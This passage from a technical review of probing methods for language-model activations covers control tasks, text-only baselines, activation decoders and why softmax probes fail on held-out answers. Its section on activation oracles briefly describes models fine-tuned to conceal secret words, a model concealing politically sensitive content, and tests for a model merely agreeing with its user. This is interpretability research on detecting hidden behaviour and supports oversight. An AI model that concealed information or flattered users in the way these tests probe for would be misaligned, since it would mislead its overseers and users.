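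Adding a penalty on the squared weights, λ/2 × ‖w‖², stops this growth. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength λ separately for each model, layer and dataset, using validation accuracy. This raised test accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across six models and six datasets, compared with a fixed, weak penalty.

Tuning like this rewards whatever does well on the validation set. If that set repeats words or answers from training, memorizing them does well too. Hewitt and Liang accordingly warn that narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy isn't enough to make a probe selective. They tested several kinds of regularization against their control tasks:

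- Limiting the probe's size worked well. They forced a linear probe to squeeze each activation into 10 numbers before scoring the tags, or gave a nonlinear probe only 10 hidden units. As the table shows, this cost almost no accuracy on the real tags and raised selectivity considerably.
- Training on fewer sentences, 4,000 or 400, helped with parts of speech, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate tag for each word. On grammatical dependencies it cost too much accuracy.
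- Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, helped at the right strength, but that strength was hard to find.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs during training, was the most popular method at the time and did not reliably help. For a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity on parts of speech from 4.2 to 3.4.
- Stopping training early made little difference on parts of speech, though it helped some nonlinear probes on dependencies.

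Regularization would not have helped the softmax probe on Llama 3's counting task. It can discourage a probe from memorizing only if the probe can express a general rule instead, and a softmax probe cannot express a rule that covers answers missing from its training data.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need a baseline but object to using the control task as one. It gives each word the same tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging depend on context. In English, for example, "love" can be a noun or a verb. They also describe a "probe" with no learned parameters that solves the control task as well as anything can. It looks up the tag each word had in training and gives the most common tag to words that weren't in the training data.

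The lookup probe illustrates well what the control task measures, but it is hardly an objection to it, since Hewitt and Liang designed the task so that only memorization would solve it. Pimentel and colleagues raise a stronger objection by asking why researchers should penalize memorization at all. Knowing a language includes having memorized thousands of words, and choosing probes for high selectivity favors probes that memorize poorly.

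Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that the probe was combining separate clues in a way that misrepresented ELMo. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall, so simple probes are more likely to misrepresent the activations.

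Memorising does no harm if the aim is only to measure how much information the activations contain. It is a problem if the aim is to find out what a language model knows, because a probe that learned a word's tag from the researchers' labels can give the right tag even if the model doesn't know it.

Pimentel and colleagues propose a different baseline, which they call a control function. It strips some information from the activation, for example by replacing the activation with a fixed vector for the word that ignores the sentence around it. They define the gain as the extra information about the property T in the full activation R:

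G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where c(R) is the stripped version. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty was 0.39 bits with fixed word vectors and 0.23 bits with BERT's activations. The gain was thus 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty of 3.61 bits. BERT came out ahead in only five of 11 languages. In several others, including Basque and Turkish, the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for the true value because stripping an activation cannot add information. The negative figures show how much the estimates depend on what a probe manages to learn from a limited training set.

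### Untrained models as a baseline

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether a control task, which assigns each word a random tag, measures only the probe's ability to memorize. If it did, a probe should score about the same on any model's activations. They compared GPT-2 with a copy whose parameters were all reset to random values. A linear probe got 48.8% of the random tags right on the trained model and 35.8% on the reset one, while a nonlinear probe got 69.6% and 45.7%. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, probably because a probe can recall a word's tag only if it can identify the word from the activations.

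Selectivity depends partly on how easily a probe can tell words apart, and Hewitt and Liang had already used this dependence to interpret their results. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on grammatical information. Selectivity is still a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, but comparisons between layers or models also reflect how easily a probe can identify the words.

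A reset model is a useful baseline because it has learned nothing, so any success a probe has with it must come from the input text and the probe's own training. When labeling real parts of speech, the linear probe of Li and colleagues scored 89.6% on the trained GPT-2 and 38.8% on the reset one. When labeling names and other entities, it scored 87.8% and 29.8%. Training had made this information much easier to extract.

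Hewitt and Liang got a very different result from a partly untrained network, which they ran on ELMo's trained word vectors. Their linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, less than a point below the score for ELMo's first layer. The word vectors helped because most words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere. Hewitt and Liang also describe a 2018 experiment in which Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that untrained networks almost matched trained ones. The untrained networks fell well behind when the probes had fewer training examples, because the probes could memorize less and depended more on what the networks had learned.

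Shuffled labels and untrained models can give quite different baselines for the same probe. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested linear probes for 164 distinctions on one layer's activations at many stages of a model's training. With shuffled labels, the probes scored 50%. Their median accuracy was 65% on the untrained model and 99.8% at the first stage after training began. A researcher who used only the shuffled labels as a baseline would credit the model with everything above 50%, including 15 points that the probes also gain on a network with random weights.

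According to *Excess Separability* (2026), researchers now broadly agree that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control. To detect whether a model saw test questions during training, the paper requires two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

### Memorizing digit pairs in arithmetic

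A probe can also get part of a calculation right by memorizing. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999, and wanted to know whether a model's activations contained the first digit of the correct sum. They realized that a linear probe could get about half the answers right by memorizing one answer for each pair of leading digits. If the numbers start with 1 and 3, for example, the sum starts with 4, or with 5 if the remaining digits carry over. A carry happens about half the time, so a probe that always answers 4 for this pair is right about half the time.

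There are only 16 pairs of leading digits, so a random split of tens of thousands of sums puts every pair in both the training and validation sets many times over. A probe can therefore benefit from memorizing these pairs even if no validation sum appeared in training. A probe that also memorized the pairs of second digits would do even better. Those digits determine whether there is a carry unless they add up to exactly 9, which happens a tenth of the time, so a complete lookup table would be right in about 95% of cases. Such a score would look like excellent evidence that the model had added the numbers, even though the table uses only digits from the question.

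For addition, Du and colleagues therefore relied on the logit lens, which involves no training. They applied it to sums that they had trained the model to get wrong. At the third of the model's four layers, the logit lens gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time, even though the model went on to output the wrong answer. A trained probe could have scored 50% by memorizing 16 digit pairs. Because the logit lens is not trained, its score is evidence that the model itself had done at least part of the addition, though perhaps only the part that ignores the carry.

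## What can be answered without the model's activations

The wording of a question often reveals much of the answer, and the digit pairs in Du and colleagues' addition task are a small example. The name "Chevrolet Impala" includes the manufacturer's name. If most of the people in a dataset are native speakers of French, "French" is a good guess for any of them. A probe that learns such regularities from its training labels can be right about cars and people that the language model has learned nothing about. High selectivity does not rule this out, because a control task's random labels remove these regularities too.

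### Guessing facts from other facts

Researchers discovered the problem while studying prompts. LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. Each question is a sentence with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", which the language model BERT must fill in. With manually written prompts, BERT got 31.1% right. LAMA's creators regarded this score as a minimum because better wording might bring out more facts. Other researchers began to search for better prompts automatically.

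Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words of the prompt with vectors and trained these on 800 facts per relation, while keeping BERT itself frozen. Their method, OptiPrompt, raised the score to 48.6%. An optimized prompt is much like a probe, since both are small sets of trained numbers attached to a frozen model. The training facts did not overlap with the test facts, so it seemed that training could not supply any answers. For example, learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help with predicting where John Donne was born.

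Zhong and colleagues tested that assumption by building two classifiers that did not use BERT. One always gave the most common answer for each relation in the training data, and it scored 17.3%. It did well on relations where one answer was much more common than the others. For "continent", for example, the most common answer in the training data was Antarctica, which was also the correct answer to 72% of the test questions.

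The other was a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word in a name occurs with each answer in training and combines the counts. It scored 24.6% overall and 62.0% on "manufacturer", where always giving the most common answer scored 8.9%. It scored 59.6% on "member of", apparently because it had learned to associate "football" in a name with FIFA.

Almost every capital, by contrast, is the answer to only one question, and both classifiers scored below 1% on capitals. BERT scored 68.0% with the handwritten prompts, and none of the optimized prompts beat that. This is much better evidence of knowledge than OptiPrompt's 86.3% on continents, because always answering "Antarctica" would have achieved most of that score.

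Zhong and colleagues then tested whether optimized prompts exploit these patterns. They reset all of BERT's parameters to random values, as Li, Cotterell and Sachan later did with GPT-2, and optimized prompts for the reset network as before. On a slightly reduced version of the benchmark, OptiPrompt still scored 19.9% with the reset network, compared with 50.8% with the real BERT. Nearly all of the reset network's correct answers were the most common answer.

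They also tried resetting only the vectors for individual words, which makes the network easier to optimize but removes what BERT had learned about each word. On "member of", OptiPrompt then scored 45.8%, and the most common answer accounted for only 2.2 points of that. The prompt must have learned which words in a name go with which answers. Finally, they fine-tuned the reset networks on the training facts to better estimate how much could be predicted this way.

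A reset network probably understates the problem, because a prompt search can exploit little in it. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for actual words, scored 0% on the fully reset network. On the real BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Even a one-word change can have this effect. When an automatic method changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", BERT went from answering "bishop" 9.5% of the time to 50.9%.

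Zhong and colleagues then split the benchmark into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if the naive Bayes classifier or either of the fine-tuned reset networks got it right, as they did for 10,546 of the 34,039 facts. OptiPrompt scored 75.6% on the easy facts and 33.0% on the hard ones. It beat handwritten prompts by 34 points on the easy facts but by only 9 on the hard ones.

BERT probably knew many of the easy facts, because the handwritten prompts, which involved no training, also did better on them (41.5%) than on the hard facts (24.3%). Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a better classifier might predict some of the hard facts, so correct answers on those may include guesses too. Training the prompts sometimes made answers worse. For example, both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt led BERT to place Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

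### The floor and the room above it

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general remedy, which is to place every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can reach without the model's activations. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. Garg then calculates how much of the room between them the probe fills:

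share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For quantities such as latitude, the score is R², the proportion of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. Always predicting the average gives an R² of 0, and perfect predictions give 1. In theory, the floor is

1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

where T is the quantity and O stands for the simple features. Var(T) is the total variation in T, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variation that remains among inputs with identical features. In practice, Garg estimates the floor by training several kinds of classifier or regression on the features, with the probe's own training examples, and scoring the best one on the test examples.

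Geography provides a worked example. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations for their names. For places around the world, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version had an R² of 0.91. Garg's simple features were counts of every sequence of two to four characters in each name. A regression on these counts has no geographical knowledge to begin with, but spelling varies from region to region, and it reached 0.61. Garg could not estimate the ceiling, because locating a place from its name takes knowledge that the training examples don't contain, and so set it to 1. The share is therefore

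(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39 ≈ 0.77

Spelling alone can account for two-thirds of the raw score, but the probe still fills about 77% of the remaining room. The claim that Llama 2 represents where places are survives this test comfortably. Garg applied it to all six of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, three of places and three of dates:

| Dataset | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Share, 7B | Share, 70B |
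|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

On the smaller model, the probes for historical figures and entertainment both had a raw score of 0.79, but the historical figures probe covered 46% of the range between its floor and the maximum score, while the entertainment probe covered 75%. The entertainment floor may be low because the split keeps all of a creator's works together, so spelling cues from one creator's titles don't help with another's.

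The New York result can be matched without the model's activations. Place names in the city often include a borough or a number, and spelling alone reaches 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The smaller model's probe scores below that interval, and the larger model's scores within it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but the larger model may just make better use of clues in the names.

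### Othello boards, true statements and users

Garg also re-examined a well-known experiment with Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes on its activations predict whether each square is black, white or empty. In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, so working out the board requires tracking every flip. Garg's floor uses only which player placed a disc on each square and when, and ignores flips. Its accuracy is 0.80, compared with only 0.74 for the linear probe, so the probe could have scored this high even if the model had not tracked flips.

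The claim holds under a different labeling. A linear probe that classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reaches 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, which covers 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The ceiling here is 1 because the moves determine the board completely. Converting "mine" to "black" requires knowing whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't swap the two labels from one turn to the next. The black-and-white probe therefore couldn't decode the flips, even though the model represented them.

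For true/false statements, Garg's text-only baseline used counts of words and letter sequences. It scored near chance on most of the datasets that Samuel Marks and Tegmark had used for their truth probes, but it reached 0.99 on "larger than" comparisons of numbers and 0.97 on "smaller than" comparisons. Probes trained and tested on those comparisons therefore reveal little beyond the text. The evidence is much stronger when the probes are tested on a new subject. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 49% on Spanish–English translations, while the probes scored 97%.

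Some other transfers look worse. The text classifier scored only 35% when it was trained on statements about cities and tested on the same statements with "not" inserted. That is well below chance, because it had memorized pairs of cities and countries whose labels were now reversed. Garg does not calculate a share in such cases. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 75% on this transfer, but the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 37%. So the claim that these probes find a general direction for truth holds for the translations but not for every change of wording.

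The weakest case concerned chatbots' impressions of their users. Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama 2's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only the words of the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98, and did just as well with only the user's messages. A second set of probes, which they used to steer the model, all scored lower than the text-only classifier.

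Language models generated these conversations by playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained clues to that attribute by design. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations from one model and tested it on those from another, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned a model's writing style. Llama 2 may well represent these attributes, but the accuracies are not evidence that it does.

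### How far to trust a floor

The floor and ceiling are both estimates, and their errors push the share in opposite directions. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only make a positive share too small. If the best possible score for world places were 0.95, the probe's share would be 88% instead of 77%. The floor is more likely to be too low, because a better text classifier could always raise it. A floor of 0.75 for world places would reduce the share to 64%. The share becomes unstable when the floor is close to 1. For users' gender, a probe score of 0.94 against a floor of 0.92 gives a share of 27%, and for education, 0.96 against 0.97 gives −24%. In such cases it is better to compare the raw scores, as Garg does.

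Choosing the features is harder than estimating the score. The letters of a name contain everything the model was given, so in principle a classifier with enough knowledge of the world could read the location from them. The floor therefore depends on which features count as simple. For the black-and-white Othello probe, a floor based only on the move number and the square's position is 0.62, and the probe covers 33% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score. With Garg's richest features, the figure is −30%, meaning the probe scores below the floor. Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at the probe scores and reporting several floors if no choice is clearly right.

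In Llama 3's counting task, the floor depends heavily on which text features are used. Garg's letter-sequence counts would give the answer almost directly, since a row of 43 m's contains "mm" 42 times. The floor would then be close to 1, and no probe could score far enough above it to show that Llama 3 had counted. With features that left out repetition and length, the floor would be near chance, and a good probe would score far above it. Neither result would show whether the probe had memorized its answers, because the floor measures only how well the answer can be predicted from the text.

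A probe below the floor may still have found something that the text features lack. Suppose an activation has lost the spelling of a name but contains some real knowledge of New York. A probe could then score worse than spelling does, even though the model had added information of its own. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, designed a method for this situation. They train one probe on the baseline features and the activation together, and another on the baseline features with zeros in place of the activation. The measure is the difference:

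Perf([B; z]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here B is the baseline, z is the activation, and Perf is the probe's performance on held-out data. The combined probe already has the baseline, so this measure captures what the activation adds and isn't lowered by baseline information the activation lacks. Pimentel and colleagues instead use control functions to compare separate probes on the full activation and the stripped one.

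The choice of method changes some conclusions, including how ELMo's two layers compare. Hewitt and Liang had suspected that word identity played a part in the difference between them. With separate probes, the first layer added 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech to ELMo's basic word vectors, and the second added 0.16. With conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the gap measured with separate probes came from information that the word vectors already contained.

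Garg's formula and conditional probing can also be combined. On the black-and-white Othello labels, adding the activations to the features lowered accuracy by 0.001, which confirms that the activations don't help a linear probe there. With the "mine or theirs" labels, adding them raised accuracy by 0.18. The same check on New York would help determine whether Llama 2's activations contain any information about the city's layout beyond what the names provide.

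Conditional probing measures how much the activations add to what can be answered without them, but not the most they could add. Garg trained small models to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, then gave them noisier data. The gain from adding the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the new data contained less information. The largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the models still achieved about 95% of it. Without knowing that maximum, one could wrongly conclude that the models' representations had become much worse.

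### Decoders that are language models

Some researchers now replace the linear probe with a second language model, which receives activations from the model under study, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in words. This decoder isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, but it has extensive knowledge of its own. If a researcher asks for a country's currency, the decoder may recognize the country in the activation and supply the currency from its own knowledge.

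Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods for putting a model's activations into words on Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts an activation into another run of a language model without extra training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first fine-tunes the decoder to answer questions about activations. On six kinds of factual question, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. Llama also scored 64% when given the original text and the question instead of activations.

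The text-only model had the same knowledge as the target, so it could be expected to give the same answers. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a decoder has read the target's knowledge, though the result does not prove that the decoders ignored the activations. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. A language model given only the reconstruction did about as well as LIT on most of the questions.

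They then fine-tuned the target on biographies that the decoders had never seen, about invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. Both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. In the reverse experiment, only the decoder had learned about the invented people. A faithful decoder should have failed, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had few possible values. Still, the scores were no better when the target had learned the facts too (15% to 33% for LIT and 18% to 47% for Patchscopes).

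More varied training may help. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained decoders called activation oracles on about a million examples, using activations only from the original target model. They report in *Activation Oracles* (2025) that, without further training, the oracles could recover biographical facts that researchers had added to versions of the model by fine-tuning and that did not appear in the input text. The decoders in the earlier test failed to find this kind of knowledge.

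Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting the words around an activation, which makes it good at reconstructing nearby text. It can then answer from the reconstruction, a problem known as text inversion. Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested for this in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, a 2026 post. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from a model's reasoning about math problems. The problem was complete in one condition and lacked a necessary fact in another. The oracle had to interpret identical words in both, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases.

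In another test, an oracle based on the Chinese model Qwen3 had to report what Qwen3 was concealing about politically sensitive subjects. An ordinary copy of Qwen3 given only the transcript did about as well. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training had apparently loosened the censorship it inherited from Qwen3, so its answers could not show what Qwen3 was concealing.

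The oracles' poor record may be partly due to how researchers scored them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to any yes-or-no question. On one test of whether a model was just agreeing with its user, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level. But the probability it gave to "yes" separated cases where the model was just agreeing from cases where it wasn't, scoring 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probabilities behind the 53 identical verdicts could likewise have shifted.

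Bauer and colleagues also wrote new training questions about what a model would write later in its reasoning, which were hard to answer from the text so far. Training on these questions made the oracles' answers more specific and more accurate, though they still often contained fabrications. Additional training on narrow tasks never made the oracles outperform simple linear probes.

Another approach trains the decoder without questions or labeled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the reward. The rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. A description can still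 contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentioned. Much of the information that helps rebuild an activation may also be about the input text.

The most direct way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this by giving the same user message to three versions of one model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different secret word. The decoder, which had been trained only on the original model, produced the correct secret word for each version at 12% to 25% of the positions in that message. Neither the text nor the decoder's general knowledge distinguishes the three versions, so the information about which word each one concealed must have come from the activations.

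## Why an ordinary classifier cannot give an answer it was never trained on

Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers in each of Llama 3's activations were the length of the row of letters, so that it was always 43 for a row of 43 m's. The softmax probe from the counting task would still be expected to score zero on an answer-disjoint split. It would fail because of its formula and the way researchers normally train it, whatever the activations contain. This explanation comes from analyzing the method that Zhang and colleagues published and is not one of their findings. They attribute the zero to memorization within the probe.

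### Swapping two unseen answers

A softmax probe ignores the order of its answers, so "42" and "43" are only the names of two rows of weights. Suppose both are unseen answers, meaning that no training example has them. Swapping the two names throughout the data would then leave the training set unchanged, and training would produce the same probe. But the swap would also exchange the correct answers to the validation questions, so a probe that had been good at telling 42 from 43 would now be bad at it. Since training produces the same probe in both cases, it can't make the probe better than chance at telling the two answers apart.

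The rows usually start from random weights, so a particular probe may favor the right name by chance. But if all the starting weights come from the same distribution, a probe is just as likely to favor the wrong one.

In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) make this argument precise. They consider training methods for which renaming the answers in the training data only renames the trained classifier's outputs. Gradient descent and two popular variants, Adam and AdaGrad, have this property if the last layer's starting weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. Huang and Li prove that if K answers are missing from training, a classifier trained this way correctly answers a question whose answer is one of them with probability at most 1/K. With 20 of the 100 lengths held out, the limit is 5%. An untrained probe would do worse,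 at about 1%, because it can also choose any of the other 80 answers.

On a random split, more training data leaves fewer answers unseen. If there are p equally common answers, n random examples leave p(1 − 1/p)ⁿ of them unseen on average. For 100 answers, that is about 37 after 100 examples and fewer than one after 500. On an answer-disjoint split, more data doesn't reduce the number of unseen answers, because the test answers are kept out of training.

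In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of symmetry to support a criticism of neural networks that Gary Marcus made in 1998. They prove that simple fully connected networks cannot extend a rule to symbols that were missing from training. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can do so when the answer is a number, such as when they learn to label short programs +1 or −1 even if the variable names are new. But when the answer is itself a new symbol, as in a program that prints it, large transformers fail even to copy it from the question. Adding one trainable parameter to each attention head lets them copy it, because the symbol's vector then has a direct path from the question to the output. The softmax probe has no such path from a question to the row of weights for an unseen answer.

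The symmetry argument has two gaps, both of which the training steps explain. First, it sets no limit on accuracy when only one answer is missing, because 1/K is then 100%. A probe could in principle learn to give that answer whenever an activation matched none of the others. Second, it doesn't explain why accuracy in the Llama 3 experiment fell below chance.

### How training pushes unseen answers down

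At each step, training moves the row of weights for answer k a little way against the gradient of the loss, which is

Σ (pₖ − 1[y = k]) z

The sum runs over the training examples. For each one, z is the activation, y is the correct answer, and pₖ is the probability the probe gives to k. The term 1[y = k] equals 1 if k is the correct answer and 0 if it isn't.

When k is correct, the bracket is negative, so the step adds a multiple of z to k's row and raises k's score on similar activations. When k is wrong, the bracket is positive and the step subtracts a multiple of z. An answer that occurs in training gets both kinds of update. For an unseen answer, the gradient is Σ pₖz, so every example subtracts from its row.

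*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the gradients for all the answers add up to zero, because the probabilities add up to one and exactly one answer is correct. The trained rows together therefore gain as much as the unseen rows lose.

Subtracting from a row does not lower its score on every activation. After a step of size η, an unseen answer's score on a new activation z′ changes by

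−η Σ pₖ (z · z′ + 1)

The 1 comes from the probe's constant term, often called the bias. So the score falls if the training activations point in broadly the same direction as the new one, which happens when all activations share a large mean. If the probe has a constant term, the score also falls when the products z · z′ are close to zero. In the counting task, the probe probably has a constant term, since linear layers normally include one, and the activations should be similar because the prompts differ only in the letter and the number of repetitions.

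If z · z′ + 1 is positive for every training example and all weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent can never give an unseen answer the highest score on z′. Every unseen answer scores below zero. The scores add up to zero because the gradients do, so at least one trained answer must score above zero. With random starting weights, an unseen answer can have the highest score until the accumulated steps outweigh the starting values. That would produce the steady fall that Zhang and colleagues saw.

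Adam makes the calculation more complicated, but it probably makes an unseen answer's score fall faster. It enlarges the steps for rows whose gradients have been small, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that this affects rare tokens most. The score could therefore keep falling at nearly full speed even after the answer's probability had become tiny.

Full-size language models have the same problem with some tokens in their vocabularies that hardly ever occur in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested 2,540 suspicious tokens in Llama 3 8B with prompts that asked the model to repeat each token. For 556 of them, the model never gave the token a probability as high as 1%. Unembeddings usually have no constant term that could lower these tokens' logits. Instead, the rows for untrained tokens all move away from the model's average output vector and end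 up pointing in a similar direction, which gives them "highly negative logits".

The rows for unseen answers also grow more alike. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two such rows by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p

where λ is the strength of weight decay, r is the greatest length an activation can have, and p is the highest probability that either answer gets on any training example. Once p is close to zero, the factor is about 1 − λη. With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 0.1% per step, to 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps. Weight decay therefore gradually removes even the accidental differences between the rows for 42 and 43.

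Google deliberately left 99 tokens unused in its Gemma 3 models, and Lazić and colleagues measured how similar their vectors had become. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.78 in the smallest model and 0.24 in the largest, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 for ordinary tokens. When they fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, the model needed about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, and fewer than 500 with adjectives or letters.

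### An example with three answers

Suppose a probe reads activations made of two numbers, and the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. The training set has one example with activation (1, 1) and answer 3, and one with activation (1, −1) and answer 1. The held-out example has activation (1, 0) and answer 2.

The probe starts with all its weights at zero and has no constant term, so every answer has a probability of 1/3. For answer 2, which is wrong on both training examples, the gradient is

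1/3 × (1, 1) + 1/3 × (1, −1) = (2/3, 0)

For answer 3, which is right on the first example and wrong on the second, it is

−2/3 × (1, 1) + 1/3 × (1, −1) = (−1/3, −1)

Answer 1 is the mirror image. One step of size 1 on both examples together gives these results:

| Answer | Weights after the step | Score on (1, 0) | Probability on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, −1) | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 (held out) | (−2/3, 0) | −0.67 | 0.16 |
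| 3 | (1/3, 1) | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The probability of the correct answer has dropped from 0.33 to about 0.16. A second step lowers it to 0.12, and further training takes it towards zero. Accuracy falls faster because it depends only on which answer is most probable, and after one step answer 2 is already the least probable.

Yet the answer is easy to read from the activations, since the second number is always the answer minus 2. Linear regression on the same two training examples finds the formula 2z₁ + z₂, which gives 3 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, −1). For the held-out activation (1, 0), it predicts 2. Regression treats the answers as quantities, with 2 halfway between 1 and 3, so swapping the names of two answers would affect it.

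The first number in each activation is always 1, so it acts as a constant term or a shared mean. Without it, the training activations would be 1 and −1, their effects on answer 2 would cancel out, and the held-out activation would be 0. Every answer would then score 0 on the held-out activation no matter how long the probe trained, and the probability of answer 2 would stay at 1/3. So without a constant term or a shared mean, the probe may stay at chance instead of falling below it, but it still doesn't learn the answer.

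A softmax probe could express the right solution. The weights (0, −2) for answer 1, (1, 0) for answer 2 and (0, 2) for answer 3 get all three examples right. The same is true of counting to 100 if the activation includes the length n. The probe only has to give each answer k the score

2kn − k²

which equals n² − (n − k)² and is therefore highest when k = n. For a row of 43 letters, answer 43 scores 1,849, and both 42 and 44 score 1,848. But training sets each row of weights using only the examples in the training set, and none of them would move the row for 43 towards these values if 43 were held out.

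### The probe for words

Zhang and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they designed the probe for ciphers and acronyms. They noted that a softmax over all tokens would have to "zero-shot predict classes", which means giving answers it had no training examples for.

Feeding the trained layer's output into Llama 3's own unembedding removes the symmetry, because the unembedding's row for "inf" already differs from every other token's row. So the 0% result on words was not inevitable, although the 0% result on counting practically was.

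Training still works against unseen tokens, though indirectly. The layer's output h changes instead of the unembedding, and for one training example the gradient with respect to h is

Σₖ pₖuₖ − uᵧ

where uₖ is the unembedding's row for token k and uᵧ is the row for the correct token. A step against this gradient moves h towards the correct token's row and away from an average of all the rows, weighted by their probabilities. Unseen tokens appear only in the average that h moves away from.

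Training can also set the layer's constants to favor the training answers as a group. Adding a fixed vector to h changes each token's score by a fixed amount, much as the constant term does in a softmax probe. By Cover's count, a vector of 4,096 numbers can separate almost any few thousand training tokens from the held-out ones, if the tokens' rows are in general position. The ReLU limits this somewhat, because it keeps negative numbers out of h.

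The ReLU also makes the right answers harder to produce, but it is probably not the reason for a score of zero. The unembedding was trained on Llama 3's own final activations, which contain both positive and negative numbers, whereas the ReLU leaves no negative numbers in h. If h had only two numbers, a token with the row (−1, −2) could therefore never score higher than one with the row (1, 1). But h has 4,096 numbers, and hardly any token will have lower weights than another at every position, so the ReLU is unlikely to rule out many tokens completely. The layer could copy the positive weights from a token's own row into h and set the rest to zero, which would usually give that token a high score.

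The downward push can't be the whole reason either. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, they also trained it to prefer the training answers to all other tokens, yet it reached over 99% on unseen answers in both word tasks. This may be because fine-tuning made only small corrections to a network that could already turn letters into words. If the probe's layer started from random weights, as such layers usually do, it had to learn the whole conversion from the training words.

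Lazić and colleagues found something similar in small transformers trained to solve logic problems. When they replaced a symbol with one missing from training, the standard model failed because it had learned never to produce that token. Models with token vectors frozen at their random starting values could handle new symbols. The word probe's unembedding was fixed in the same way. However, the logic problems contained the symbols the models had to write, whereas the coded word in a question whose answer is "infidel" does not contain the token "inf".

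### Bias towards seen classes

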